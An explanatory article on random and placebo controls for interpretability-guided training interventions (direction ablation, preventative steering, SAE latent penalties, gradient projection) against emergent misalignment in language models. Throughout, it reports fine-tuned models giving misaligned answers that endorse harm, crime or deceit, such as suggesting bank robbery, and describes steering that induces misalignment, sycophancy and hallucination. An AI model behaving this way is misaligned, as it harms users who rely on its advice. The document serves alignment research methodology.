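# Random and placebo controls for interpretability-guided training interventions

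## What a placebo control means for a change made inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, and researchers now use some of its findings to train models. They find a pattern inside a language model that seems to stand for a concept, remove, add or penalise it during training, and report that the model behaves better. A placebo control repeats the same operation on a substitute that should have nothing to do with the concept, most often a random pattern. If the substitute helps just as much, the improvement did not depend on the concept. Most published comparisons made during training concern one failure, emergent misalignment, in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

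*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides a typical case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and sampled 100 answers to each. Of the 800 answers, 38 (4.75%) made sense and were misaligned, meaning roughly that they endorsed harm, crime or deceit. They had also found a direction inside the model that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones, and they read it as a "persona", a bad character that the model can imitate. They repeated the training while deleting this direction from a band of late layers throughout. When they switched the deletion off after training and asked the same questions, the rate fell to 1.62%.

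That result suggests that the training had worked through the persona, but doesn't prove it. Deleting anything from a network while it trains may interfere with learning, and a model that has learned its bad lesson less well would also score better. So Drake and Eberstadt repeated the training and deleted a random direction instead. The rate was 4.38%, close to where it had started.

### Directions, projection and steering

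Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen2.5-32B, the list has 5,120 numbers. Its values at a given moment are called activations. The list is a vector, so we can measure how far it points in any given direction. In this literature, a direction is a vector of length one that is supposed to represent a concept, so that the further the activations lie along it, the more of the concept is present. Drake and Eberstadt computed their direction as the difference between the average activations over misaligned answers and the average over aligned answers.

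Another way to find directions is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is called an SAE latent and has its own direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after the model was trained on bad advice, then selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most effective one, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

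Researchers can project out a direction or steer along it. Projection, also called ablation, removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If the direction is east and the activations point three steps east and four steps north, projection leaves the four steps north. Several directions span a subspace, whose rank is the number of directions, and projection can remove a whole subspace in the same way. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction. Researchers can use either method during training or on a finished model. Wang and colleagues steered finished models and found that adding their persona latent made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, while subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. OpenAI acknowledges that steered answers sometimes break off or stop making sense, and compares the method to a "blunt instrument". Wang and colleagues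 therefore limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The training also comes in two forms. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Drake and Eberstadt used both methods to train on identical insecure code and measured 3.41% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning, pooled over four runs each. If a control used a different training method from the intervention, a difference in their results could therefore come from the method rather than the intervention.

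### Emergent misalignment and how researchers score it

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers to roughly 20% of unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Other kinds of bad data can also cause it. When OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, the first item on its list was robbing a bank.

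To measure the effect, researchers ask the trained model free-form questions unrelated to its training data and have another language model, the judge, score the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) prints a common pair of judge prompts, one for alignment and one for coherence. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and an alignment score of 0 means "completely misaligned with human values". An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

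The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned, but it can also make the misalignment rate misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), steering an otherwise unmodified model more strongly raised the misalignment rate until the text became incoherent, and then the rate dropped. Anyone looking only at the rate could have mistaken that drop for a recovery.

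Research groups also differ on the denominator. Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, so an incoherent one counts as not misaligned, while Betley and colleagues divide by coherent answers only. When Drake and Eberstadt reran the Betley recipe on a coding model, the misalignment rate was 4.8% of all answers, or 6.6% of coherent ones. Wang and colleagues resample incoherent answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) drops refusals and stray code, whereas *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) counts refusals as aligned.

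The choice of denominator matters because interventions can leave different shares of usable answers, as when a deletion garbles the text. Dividing by all answers makes such a deletion appear to remove the unwanted behavior. Dividing by coherent answers compares only those that happen to remain in each condition, so *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps filtered answers in the denominator as zeros. It is probably safest to report both rates alongside the share of coherent answers.

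A misalignment rate of a few per cent may also be less alarming than it sounds, and it has to be compared with the background rate. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on non-malicious data about aesthetic and scatological preferences and still classed 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers as misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt's baseline, a model trained on secure code, scored 0.25% in the run described above, so their 4.75% is well above the background in their set-up. Some apparent cases of misalignment are only the behaviour the model was trained to produce. A model trained on risky financial advice will give risky advice when asked how to make a quick buck, so *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts only answers outside the training domain.

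Judges are decent but not perfect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two of them (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). One of the two Oxford researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed on 176. But of the 80 answers the judge had flagged as misaligned, the researcher confirmed only 60. These figures don't estimate the overall error rate, because the sample deliberately contained many flagged answers, but such errors matter when interpreting effects of two or three percentage points.

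### Placebos, sham operations and negative controls

The idea of a placebo comes from medicine, where the definition is broader than the popular one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes a placebo as an identical-looking treatment without the test drug. It is meant to control for every influence on the patient other than the drug's own action, including expectation, the natural course of the disease, and the effect of being in a trial.

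A model has no expectations, but the other items on the list have counterparts in training. The natural course of the disease corresponds to random variation between training runs. Five runs of Drake and Eberstadt's untreated LoRA recipe, differing only in the random seed, gave rates from 0.12% to 5.50%. Being in a trial corresponds to training with any intervention at all. The experiment therefore needs a target arm, in which researchers intervene on the chosen direction, and a control arm, in which they do the same thing to a substitute. Blinding corresponds to using a judge that is not told which arm an answer came from.

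A placebo control for a change made inside a neural network is more like placebo surgery than a sugar pill. *Feasibility of surgical randomised controlled trials with a placebo arm* points out that a surgical placebo, which many authors prefer to call a "sham", has to imitate the operation. Deleting a random direction is a sham in this sense because it really does remove something from the network. In surgery, the real operation often does no better than the sham. *The use of placebo in randomised surgical clinical trials* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2013) analysed 52 trials and found that patients improved in both arms in 38 of them, but the real operation beat the placebo in only 25.

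Placebo effects are not always large. *Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* compared trials that used a sham with trials that did not operate on the control group, and found an average difference of about 0.2 points on a ten-point pain scale. According to the review, a sham is unnecessary once surgery has repeatedly failed to beat no surgery. Similarly, the random arm would be unnecessary if deleting the persona direction had not lowered the rate.

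Epidemiologists, who often cannot run experiments, use a related idea called a negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace it to laboratory scientists who repeat an experiment with a key ingredient left out. Under the definition most epidemiologists follow, a negative-control exposure must not cause the outcome and must be subject to the same distortions as the exposure under study. For a model, the substitute direction should not carry the concept and should disturb the network in the same way as the real one. The second condition is much harder to meet, and a random direction does not automatically meet it.

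Experiments can also include negative-control outcomes, which the treatment should not change. In the persona experiment, the narrow habit of writing insecure code can serve as one. The rate of insecure code was 8.0% in the target arm and 10.4% in the control arm, so the model had still learned most of what the data taught. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that abandon correct answers, uses a different kind of negative control. It ablates a direction that had failed the study's validation tests. If removing this rejected direction changed behaviour, the operation would be disturbing the model in some generic way.

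A placebo can have effects of its own. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) give the example of coffee in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*. Comparing coffee with decaf isolates the effect of caffeine, even though decaf may well affect blood pressure by itself, while a comparison with water would include the effects of coffee's other ingredients. Random directions can also have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a model toward and away from social events in narratives, a random direction alone lowered the rate of such events by 6.58 percentage points at one strength. The chosen direction still moved the rate 23.70 points up and 17.78 down relative to the random one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models from Chinese toward English, and concluded that specificity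 should be judged against a model's background sensitivity. An effect is specific if it depends on which direction is used, and not only on the size or kind of the disturbance.

*Negative controls* warns that a control arm can show no change even when biases are present, because they can cancel out. For example, random deletion might weaken both a model's safety training and its grasp of the bad data, and the two effects could offset each other.

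### Three comparisons and the surviving share

The FDA guidance distinguishes two purposes of a trial, showing that a treatment works and showing how it compares with other treatments, and it recommends several control groups when one is not enough. For interventions on models, it helps to distinguish three comparisons, all of which Drake and Eberstadt ran. Their rival method was inoculation, which adds a note to the training prompts that presents the insecure code as a legitimate, requested exercise.

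| Compared with | Question | Misaligned answers, comparison arm vs persona deletion (Drake and Eberstadt, first run) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Does the procedure change behaviour? | 4.75% vs 1.62% |
| Placebo (random direction) | Does it matter which direction one deletes? | 4.38% vs 1.62% |
| Rival method (inoculation) | Is this the best available treatment? | 0.00% vs 1.62% |

Persona deletion works better than the placebo but worse than inoculation, the rival method. Inoculation is therefore the better choice here for someone who wants a safe model. For someone who wants to know whether the persona direction matters, the relevant comparison is with the random arm.

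To express how much of an effect the placebo leaves standing, let B be the untreated rate, C the rate in the control arm and T the rate in the target arm. The surviving share is

(C − T) / (B − T).

In a hypothetical example, 20% of answers are misaligned without treatment, 5% after deleting the chosen direction, and 14% after deleting a random one. Deleting the chosen direction therefore lowers the rate by 15 points, and the placebo lowers it by 6. Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves 9 of the 15 points, so the surviving share is 9/15, or 0.6. A share of 1 means the placebo had no effect, and a share of 0 means it worked as well as deleting the chosen direction.

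In the persona experiment, the share is 0.88 over all answers and 0.75 within coherent prose. The second decimal of each figure is not very reliable, because the untreated and random arms differ by three answers out of 800. With another random seed, the random arm did worse than no treatment (6.00% against 5.50%), and the share rose to 1.11.

The judge's errors cancel out of this ratio if the rates at which it misses misaligned answers and wrongly flags other answers are the same in all three arms. They do not cancel if one arm produces stranger text that the judge misreads more often. The subtraction also assumes that both deletions cause the same amount of generic disturbance, and whether they do depends on how closely the substitute matches the original.

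The ratio is useless when B and T are nearly equal, because its denominator is then mostly noise. A trial with this problem lacks what the FDA guidance calls assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. For example, Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned code model gave only one misaligned answer in 800, so no deletion could measurably reduce its misalignment.

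The formula also loses its meaning when the intervention and the placebo change the rate of misaligned answers in opposite directions. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and steered it away from a persona direction during training. This steering raised the rate from 22.1% to 31.3%, while steering along a random direction lowered it to 17.8%. The formula gives 1.47, which looks better than 0.88 even though the intervention made the model worse. In such a case, only the three separate rates are informative.

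## How the training interventions work

Deleting a persona direction is one of four ways researchers have intervened on a concept while a model trains. The four differ in which part of a training step they change. A step begins with the forward pass, in which the model reads a training example, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model predicts each next token from the final result. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the answer in the training data. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each activation or weight would raise or lower the loss. Finally, an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

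Projection and steering change the activations in the forward pass. A penalty changes the loss. Gradient projection changes only the gradient, before the optimiser uses it.

### Projecting activations

Projection needs one or more directions that researchers have found beforehand. They put these into a matrix V, with one column per direction. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. If h is the residual stream for one token, projection replaces it with

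h′ = h − VVᵀh

Vᵀh lists how far h points along each direction. Multiplying this list by V gives the part of h inside the subspace, which is then subtracted from h. The directions of SAE latents are usually not perpendicular, so researchers must first convert them into a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace. Otherwise, the formula would subtract the overlap between two directions twice.

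Helena Casademunt and colleagues published a version of this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, CAFT takes directions from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. CAFT projects these directions out during fine-tuning, then evaluates the model without the projection. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, which requires training a misaligned model first. A later paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), varies where the projection happens, applying CAFT at a single layer halfway through the model on every forward pass of fine-tuning.

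V can also be found without a misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* runs an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer is identical, the difference in activations reflects the description of the writer. The subspace consists of four directions that capture most of this difference, and the experiment removes one such subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, out of 48.

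Projection affects the backward pass too. The gradient travels back through the same formula and loses its part along V:

gradient at h = (I − VVᵀ) × gradient at h′

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose that projection removes east, and that the loss would fall fastest if the activations after the projection moved two steps east and one step north. The earlier layers receive only the signal to go north. So projection does two things at once: later layers can't use what earlier layers have written along V, and earlier layers get no signal to write more of it.

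Both effects hold only where the projection is applied. Earlier layers can still pass the component to one another and convert it into one that points in a different direction, which the projection doesn't remove. Later layers can write along V again. With projections at layers 18, 24 and 30, for example, layer 20 could write along V and layer 22 could read the result. Drake and Eberstadt's deletion leaves less room for this because it covers a band of neighbouring layers.

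Evaluating with the projection off is a stricter test than leaving it on, because it measures what training has put into the weights rather than how the model behaves with the component along V removed. That component returns when the projection is off, since the original weights that write along V are still there. Its strength may have changed, because the projection doesn't stop the inputs to those weights from changing for other reasons.

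### Steering during training

Steering adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + av

The direction v again comes from earlier work, and the number a sets the strength. A positive a pushes the activations toward the concept, and a negative a pushes them away. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient as it passes back through this point. But the later layers now work from shifted activations, which changes the loss and the gradient that arrives from those layers. Over many steps the weights adapt to the shift, and this adaptation remains when researchers remove the vector after training.

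To prevent bad traits, Runjin Chen and colleagues steer the model toward those traits during training, a method they call preventative steering. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), the company's summary of their work, compares the method to a vaccine because a dose of "evil" during training makes the model more resilient to evil training data. The proposed explanation is that the model no longer has to change its personality to fit the data, because the researchers have already supplied that change.

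A toy example makes this explanation precise. Let x be how strongly the model's own weights express the trait. It starts at 0, and the training data fit best when the total amount of the trait is 1. If s is the amount that steering supplies, training minimises

(x + s − 1)²

Without steering (s = 0), the model learns x = 1. With s = +1, the total is already right, so x stays at 0. With s = −1, the model offsets the steering by learning x = 2. In general, it learns x = 1 − s.

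While the steering is on, the total is 1 in all three cases, so the three models fit the data equally well. The totals differ only when the steering is switched off, becoming 1, 0 and 2. The benefit of preventative steering therefore depends on switching it off. The same arithmetic may explain why steering away from the persona during training left Drake and Eberstadt's model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt offer a similar interpretation, in which the optimiser compensates for the subtraction by moving further along the direction. Projection leaves no such deficit to make up along the direction, because x does not affect the loss at that point, however large it becomes.

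The toy example assumes that the trait helps the model fit the data. The slope of the loss starts at −2, so a little more of the trait would lower the loss. Drake and Eberstadt checked this assumption in Qwen2.5-32B by slightly steering the model before any fine-tuning and measuring the corresponding slope. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random direction, so the persona did help the model predict insecure code. However, the persona slope on secure code was −0.37, which suggests that much of the help had nothing to do with the code being insecure.

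The toy example also applies to harmless data. If such data fit best when the total is 0, steering by s should teach the model x = −s, leaving it with less of the trait than it started with. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests this on correct medical advice. Steering toward sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user insincerely) and toward hallucination (making up facts) during training brought both scores from above zero to about zero, although the data did not encourage either trait. This matches the toy example, but the experiment has no random vector for comparison, so a more general effect of steering could also explain the result.

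Researchers must choose the vector, the layers and the strength. To build a persona vector like those of Chen and colleagues, Drake and Eberstadt sampled 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct under instructions to be evil and 1,000 under instructions to be ethical. They discarded incoherent answers, refusals and answers that did not match the instruction, which left 479 evil and 996 ethical answers. The vector is again the difference between the average activations for the two groups. For their own training experiments at this model size, they used a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice and subtracted it at layers 38 to 40, at two or four times its original length.

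Strengths from different experiments are hard to compare. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* steers at every layer, and a coefficient of 1.25 is enough to return hallucination to its original level in one task. Each layer's addition stays in the residual stream and the next layer adds another, so this coefficient isn't necessarily weaker than a factor of four. Projections don't accumulate this way, because once the component along a direction is gone, projecting it out again changes nothing unless some layer has written it back.

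### Penalising SAE latents

A softer approach is to let the activations change but penalize certain changes. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) does this with a short list of SAE latents. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and an SAE with about 131,000 latents applied to the output of layer 20.

To choose the latents, they first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice until it became misaligned. They then compared it with the original on 44 prompts designed to bring out unsafe behaviour, and narrowed down the candidates in three stages:

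1. **Change in activity.** They averaged each latent's activity over all tokens in both models. They kept the 250 latents whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. **Steering at a fixed strength.** They steered the original model along each latent's direction, in the sense in which fine-tuning had moved that latent, and recorded how much misalignment this induced. They steered the misaligned model the opposite way and recorded how much misalignment this repaired. They added the two effects together and kept up to 40 latents from each group.
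3. **Steering at a calibrated strength.** Some latents garble the text sooner than others. For each remaining latent, they tried strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and took the highest one at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They ranked the latents by their effects at that strength and kept 20.

A steering strength of 1 corresponds to the typical length of an activation vector at layer 20. In the second stage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered the original model at 0.7 and the misaligned one at 0.4, so these were large disturbances. The main results use latents selected by a slight variant of the third stage, which keeps only latents that both induce and repair misalignment, then ranks them by repair alone. They saw no meaningful difference in performance between the two versions.

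The first stage alone can't show that a latent matters, because fine-tuning changes many latents that have no influence on misalignment. The steering stages are meant to filter these out. Wang and colleagues chose their ten persona latents in a similar way, but BLOCK-EM also considers latents whose activity falls.

Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, with an extra term in the loss. Let zₖ be the activity of latent k in the model during training, and let bₖ be its activity in a frozen copy of the original model that reads the same text. K⁺ is the set of chosen latents that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ is the set of those that fell. The extra term is

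L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ(k in K⁺) max(0, zₖ − bₖ)² + Σ(k in K⁻) max(0, bₖ − zₖ)² ]

and the total loss is

L_total = L_task + λ L_block

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty applies to a latent in K⁺ only when training raises its activity above its value in the original model. Suppose that value is 0.5. If training raises it to 0.8, the excess is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If training lowers it to 0.2, the penalty is zero. For a latent in K⁻, the penalty applies only to decreases. Because the excess is squared, the push back toward the original value grows in proportion to the excess. A small excess therefore adds very little penalty, so the change is discouraged but not forbidden.

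BLOCK-EM directly affects training only through an additional gradient, without adding anything to the activations or removing anything from them. This gradient starts at the SAE's reading of layer 20 and flows back through layers 1 to 20. Layers 21 to 32 receive only the gradient of the ordinary loss, so they could learn to produce the bad behaviour from whatever the penalty allows through. To prevent this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran a version in which they froze the later layers. The penalty and the frozen copy exist only during training, so there is nothing to switch off at evaluation.

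The penalty also applies only to the answers in the training data, whereas the researchers chose the latents using a separate set of safety prompts. It therefore has an effect only if training would also have raised or lowered those latents on the training answers, which might be about finance, for example. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs, training drove the penalty close to zero, so the chosen latents stayed near their original values or moved in the permitted direction on the training answers. The model could still have learned the same behaviour through other latents.

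### Projecting the weight gradient

The fourth operation removes a subspace from the weight updates and leaves the activations alone. Some weight matrices in each layer write directly into the residual stream. If G is the gradient for such a matrix, each column of G is a vector in the residual stream, and gradient projection replaces G with

G′ = G − VVᵀG

This intervention aims to keep training from increasing the matrix's output along V. It doesn't change the forward pass or the loss, so again nothing needs to be switched off at evaluation.

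Gradient projection uses a formula similar to the one for activation projection and has a similar effect on the gradient. When a matrix writes into the residual stream just before an activation projection, the backward pass already produces a gradient with no component along V. Gradient projection imposes the same restriction without removing the activations' component along V from the forward pass.

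Training can still easily increase the trait component under gradient projection. Suppose a neuron has activity u and writes along the trait direction with weight w, so the trait component is x = wu. Gradient projection holds w fixed, but if w is already 1 in the original model, changes in earlier layers can raise u from 0 to 1, which also raises x from 0 to 1. Activation projection would remove x however large u became.

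This may help to explain a result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, where activation projection prevented misalignment but gradient projection with the same subspace had almost no effect on it. The paper's explanation is that the weight changes behind the misalignment lie mostly outside this subspace. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights. The activation projection experiment trained seven types of matrix in each layer, while the gradient projection experiment trained only the two that write into the residual stream, so each result has to be compared with its own control.

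Researchers can also build the subspace from weights. In another experiment, the same paper extracts eight shared directions from the weight changes of already misaligned models and prevents a new fine-tuning run from writing into them. This version at least targets directions that misaligned models are known to have used.

A gradient with no component along V can still change the weights slightly along V, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the entries. For example, the gradient (4, −3) is perpendicular to the direction (0.6, 0.8), but the vector of its signs, (1, −1), is not. Preventing any weight change along V would require projecting the final update instead of the gradient. The same applies to the gradients that activation projection produces.

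### The toy example with two coordinates

So far, the toy model could fit its data only by acquiring the trait. Real models often have alternatives. A model trained on insecure code could become generally malicious, or it could just learn to write insecure code. Let x stand for the first outcome and y for the second, and let training minimise (x + y − 1)², with both starting at 0. The table shows where gradient descent ends up under each operation. The last column gives x + y after any projection or steering is turned off, and a sum of 1 means the model fits the data.

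| Operation during training | x (trait) | y (narrow skill) | x + y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Projecting out x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steering x by +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering x by −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalising increases in x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing the gradient for x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Projection removes x from the calculation, so the model has to fit the data through y alone. When the projection is switched off, x is still 0 and the model keeps the skill. Researchers hope for this outcome, but it requires a second route, because without y the model could not learn the task at all.

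The penalty reaches the same solution, but more slowly. At first both x and y grow, and then x shrinks as y replaces it, so a run that stops early would keep some of the trait. Without y, training would balance the task against the penalty and settle at x = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.1 for λ = 9 and above zero for any finite λ.

Steering by +1 prevents the model from learning the trait, but it also prevents it from learning the skill, because the loss starts at zero, leaving nothing to learn. The example exaggerates this side effect. Steering adds the same vector to every token, and one vector cannot supply the details of a thousand different answers. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. The model later answered 93% of questions about these facts correctly when trained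 without steering, and 79% when trained with enough steering to prevent a rise in hallucination.

Projecting out x and removing its gradient give identical results in the table only because x starts at 0. If the original model already had x = 0.4, projection would still exclude x from the total during training, so y would grow to 1 and the total would be 1.4 once the projection was turned off. With only its gradient removed, x would still contribute 0.4, so y would stop at 0.6. A model trained under projection can therefore overshoot when the projection is turned off, because it has learned to compensate for the missing component.

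The favourable rows also depend on y being harmless. If y is a second way of being malicious, projection, the penalty and gradient projection only move the bad behaviour from one direction to another. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think something like this happened when they trained for longer and misalignment returned despite the penalty.

A random control in this example would apply the same operation to a third coordinate, z, which does not appear in the loss. Projecting out z or steering along it would not change where the model ends, which is x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. In a real network, a random control may have some effect, because a random direction overlaps slightly with many directions that the model uses.

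## How an intervention can help without using the concept it targets

In a real network, intervening on a direction unrelated to misbehaviour can still change how closely the model fits its training data, how much unwanted behaviour it learns and what kind of text it writes after training. Any of these changes can lower the misalignment rate.

### Regularisation

Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new data. If an intervention on activations has this effect, it should also help with tasks unrelated to the concept.

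In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, for example, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) added an "evil" persona vector during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment, and checked whether this interfered with harmless tasks. One task was FoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese. Without steering, the trained model gave exactly the reference answer to 40.7% of the questions. With steering, it did so for 42.5% at strength 1, 45.1% at strength 2 and 48.9% at strength 5. These are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point at most, so the rise isn't seed noise.

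It is hard to see why a vector for evil would help with Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues suggest the vector may act as a regulariser that prevents overfitting, but say the reason isn't fully clear. They compared the vector with no steering and with other defences, but not with a random vector, so we don't know whether any vector of the same length would have done as well.

One of the other defences was a KL penalty, which raises the loss when the model's predictions on the training data drift from those of the original model. It contains no information about personas, yet in a single run it raised the FoQA score from 41.6% to 44.6%. An inoculation prompt calling the model "an evil, malicious assistant" also helped, with an average of 43.2% over five runs. That could mean that the concept of evil matters, or that any odd prompt would help. Because answers are scored by exact match, steering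 might also raise the score by making them shorter or closer to the wording of the passage. If steering instead works by reducing overfitting, it should raise the loss on the training questions and lower it on new ones.

The benefit doesn't extend to every task. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, but fell to 38.3% with steering by the evil vector at strength 5.

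Random noise has a longer record as a regulariser. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added it to the embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. At each training step they drew every entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1, then multiplied it by

α / √(Ld)

where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries per token, and α sets the strength. The noise for a whole text then has a length of about α/√3. With 100 tokens, 4,096 entries per token and α = 5, no entry moves by more than 0.008.

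Adding this tiny amount of noise while training LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model from 29.8% to 64.7%. The noise also raised the loss on the training data and slightly lowered it on a different dataset, as expected of a regulariser. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change.

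The answers had also become almost three times as long, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues checked how much this mattered in the older LLaMA-1, whose win rate was 32.4% when trained without noise and 62.0% when trained with it. Asking the model trained without noise for long, comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48.0%. Preventing it from stopping early made its answers slightly longer than the noise-trained model's, but its win rate was only 38.6%. So length seems to explain at most part of the gain.

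Later results are less impressive. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that NEFTune added at most 0.32 percentage points on base models other than Llama-2-7B and did not consistently improve scores on MT-Bench, another judged test. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) added noise to hidden layers instead. One setting raised Mistral-7B's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 44.34 to 45.84, but other settings did not beat ordinary fine-tuning. When many settings are tried, the best one will score well partly by luck.

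A noise arm can't replace a random-vector arm, because a steering vector stays the same throughout training and the weights can adapt to it, whereas NEFTune draws new noise at each step, which the model can't learn to subtract. To find out whether persona steering merely regularises, researchers need to add a fixed random vector at the same layers and strength, and compare it with the persona vector on a harmless task. A random vector can have a real effect, as it did in Drake and Eberstadt's medical runs, where it lowered misalignment.

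### Weaker learning

An intervention that only slows learning can appear to prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-1 LoRA on insecure code at a very low learning rate, and none of the model's 800 answers were misaligned. But the model also wrote no code when tested on the narrow skill of writing insecure code. When trained at about three times that learning rate, it learned the skill, and 10.4% of its answers were misaligned.

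In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projecting out the persona subspace during training lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data taught. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank did not prevent misalignment, so the choice of subspace matters. However, the persona subspace may be necessary for learning this data at all. The random control can't rule this out, because it doesn't weaken learning to the same degree.

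A better test compares interventions at equal performance on the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues tried several strengths of persona steering and the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the rate of misaligned answers on the training topic (narrow) and on general questions (broad). For each dataset, the table pairs the two settings whose narrow rates are closest.

| Bad training data | No defence, narrow / broad | KL penalty, narrow / broad | Persona steering, narrow / broad |
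|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 51.6% / 4.0% | 50.2% / 0.5% | 50.2% / 0.7% |
| Medical advice | 51.7% / 19.8% | 52.5% / 10.3% | 52.6% / 2.5% |
| Legal advice | 22.7% / 25.3% | 9.2% / 3.0% | 8.9% / 3.4% |
| Security advice | 16.8% / 26.3% | 6.6% / 2.0% | 6.2% / 1.8% |

On medical advice, persona steering did much better than the penalty at the same level of narrow learning, so weaker learning can't explain its advantage. On the other three datasets, the two were about equal, even though the penalty contains no information about evil. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

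In the legal and security runs, both defences also cut the narrow rate by more than half, so weaker learning may account for some of the drop in broad misalignment. But broad misalignment can fall without this loss of learning. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of specially selected harmless examples, the legal model kept a narrow rate of 21.7% and its broad rate fell to 0.8%.

The same check complicates the comparison between persona deletion and inoculation. In Drake and Eberstadt's first run, inoculation eliminated misaligned answers, but it also lowered the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure from 27.8% to 9.7%. Inoculation may therefore have succeeded partly because the model learned less of the insecure coding it was trained on. This is less of a concern when comparing persona deletion with random deletion, since those two models wrote insecure code at similar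 rates.

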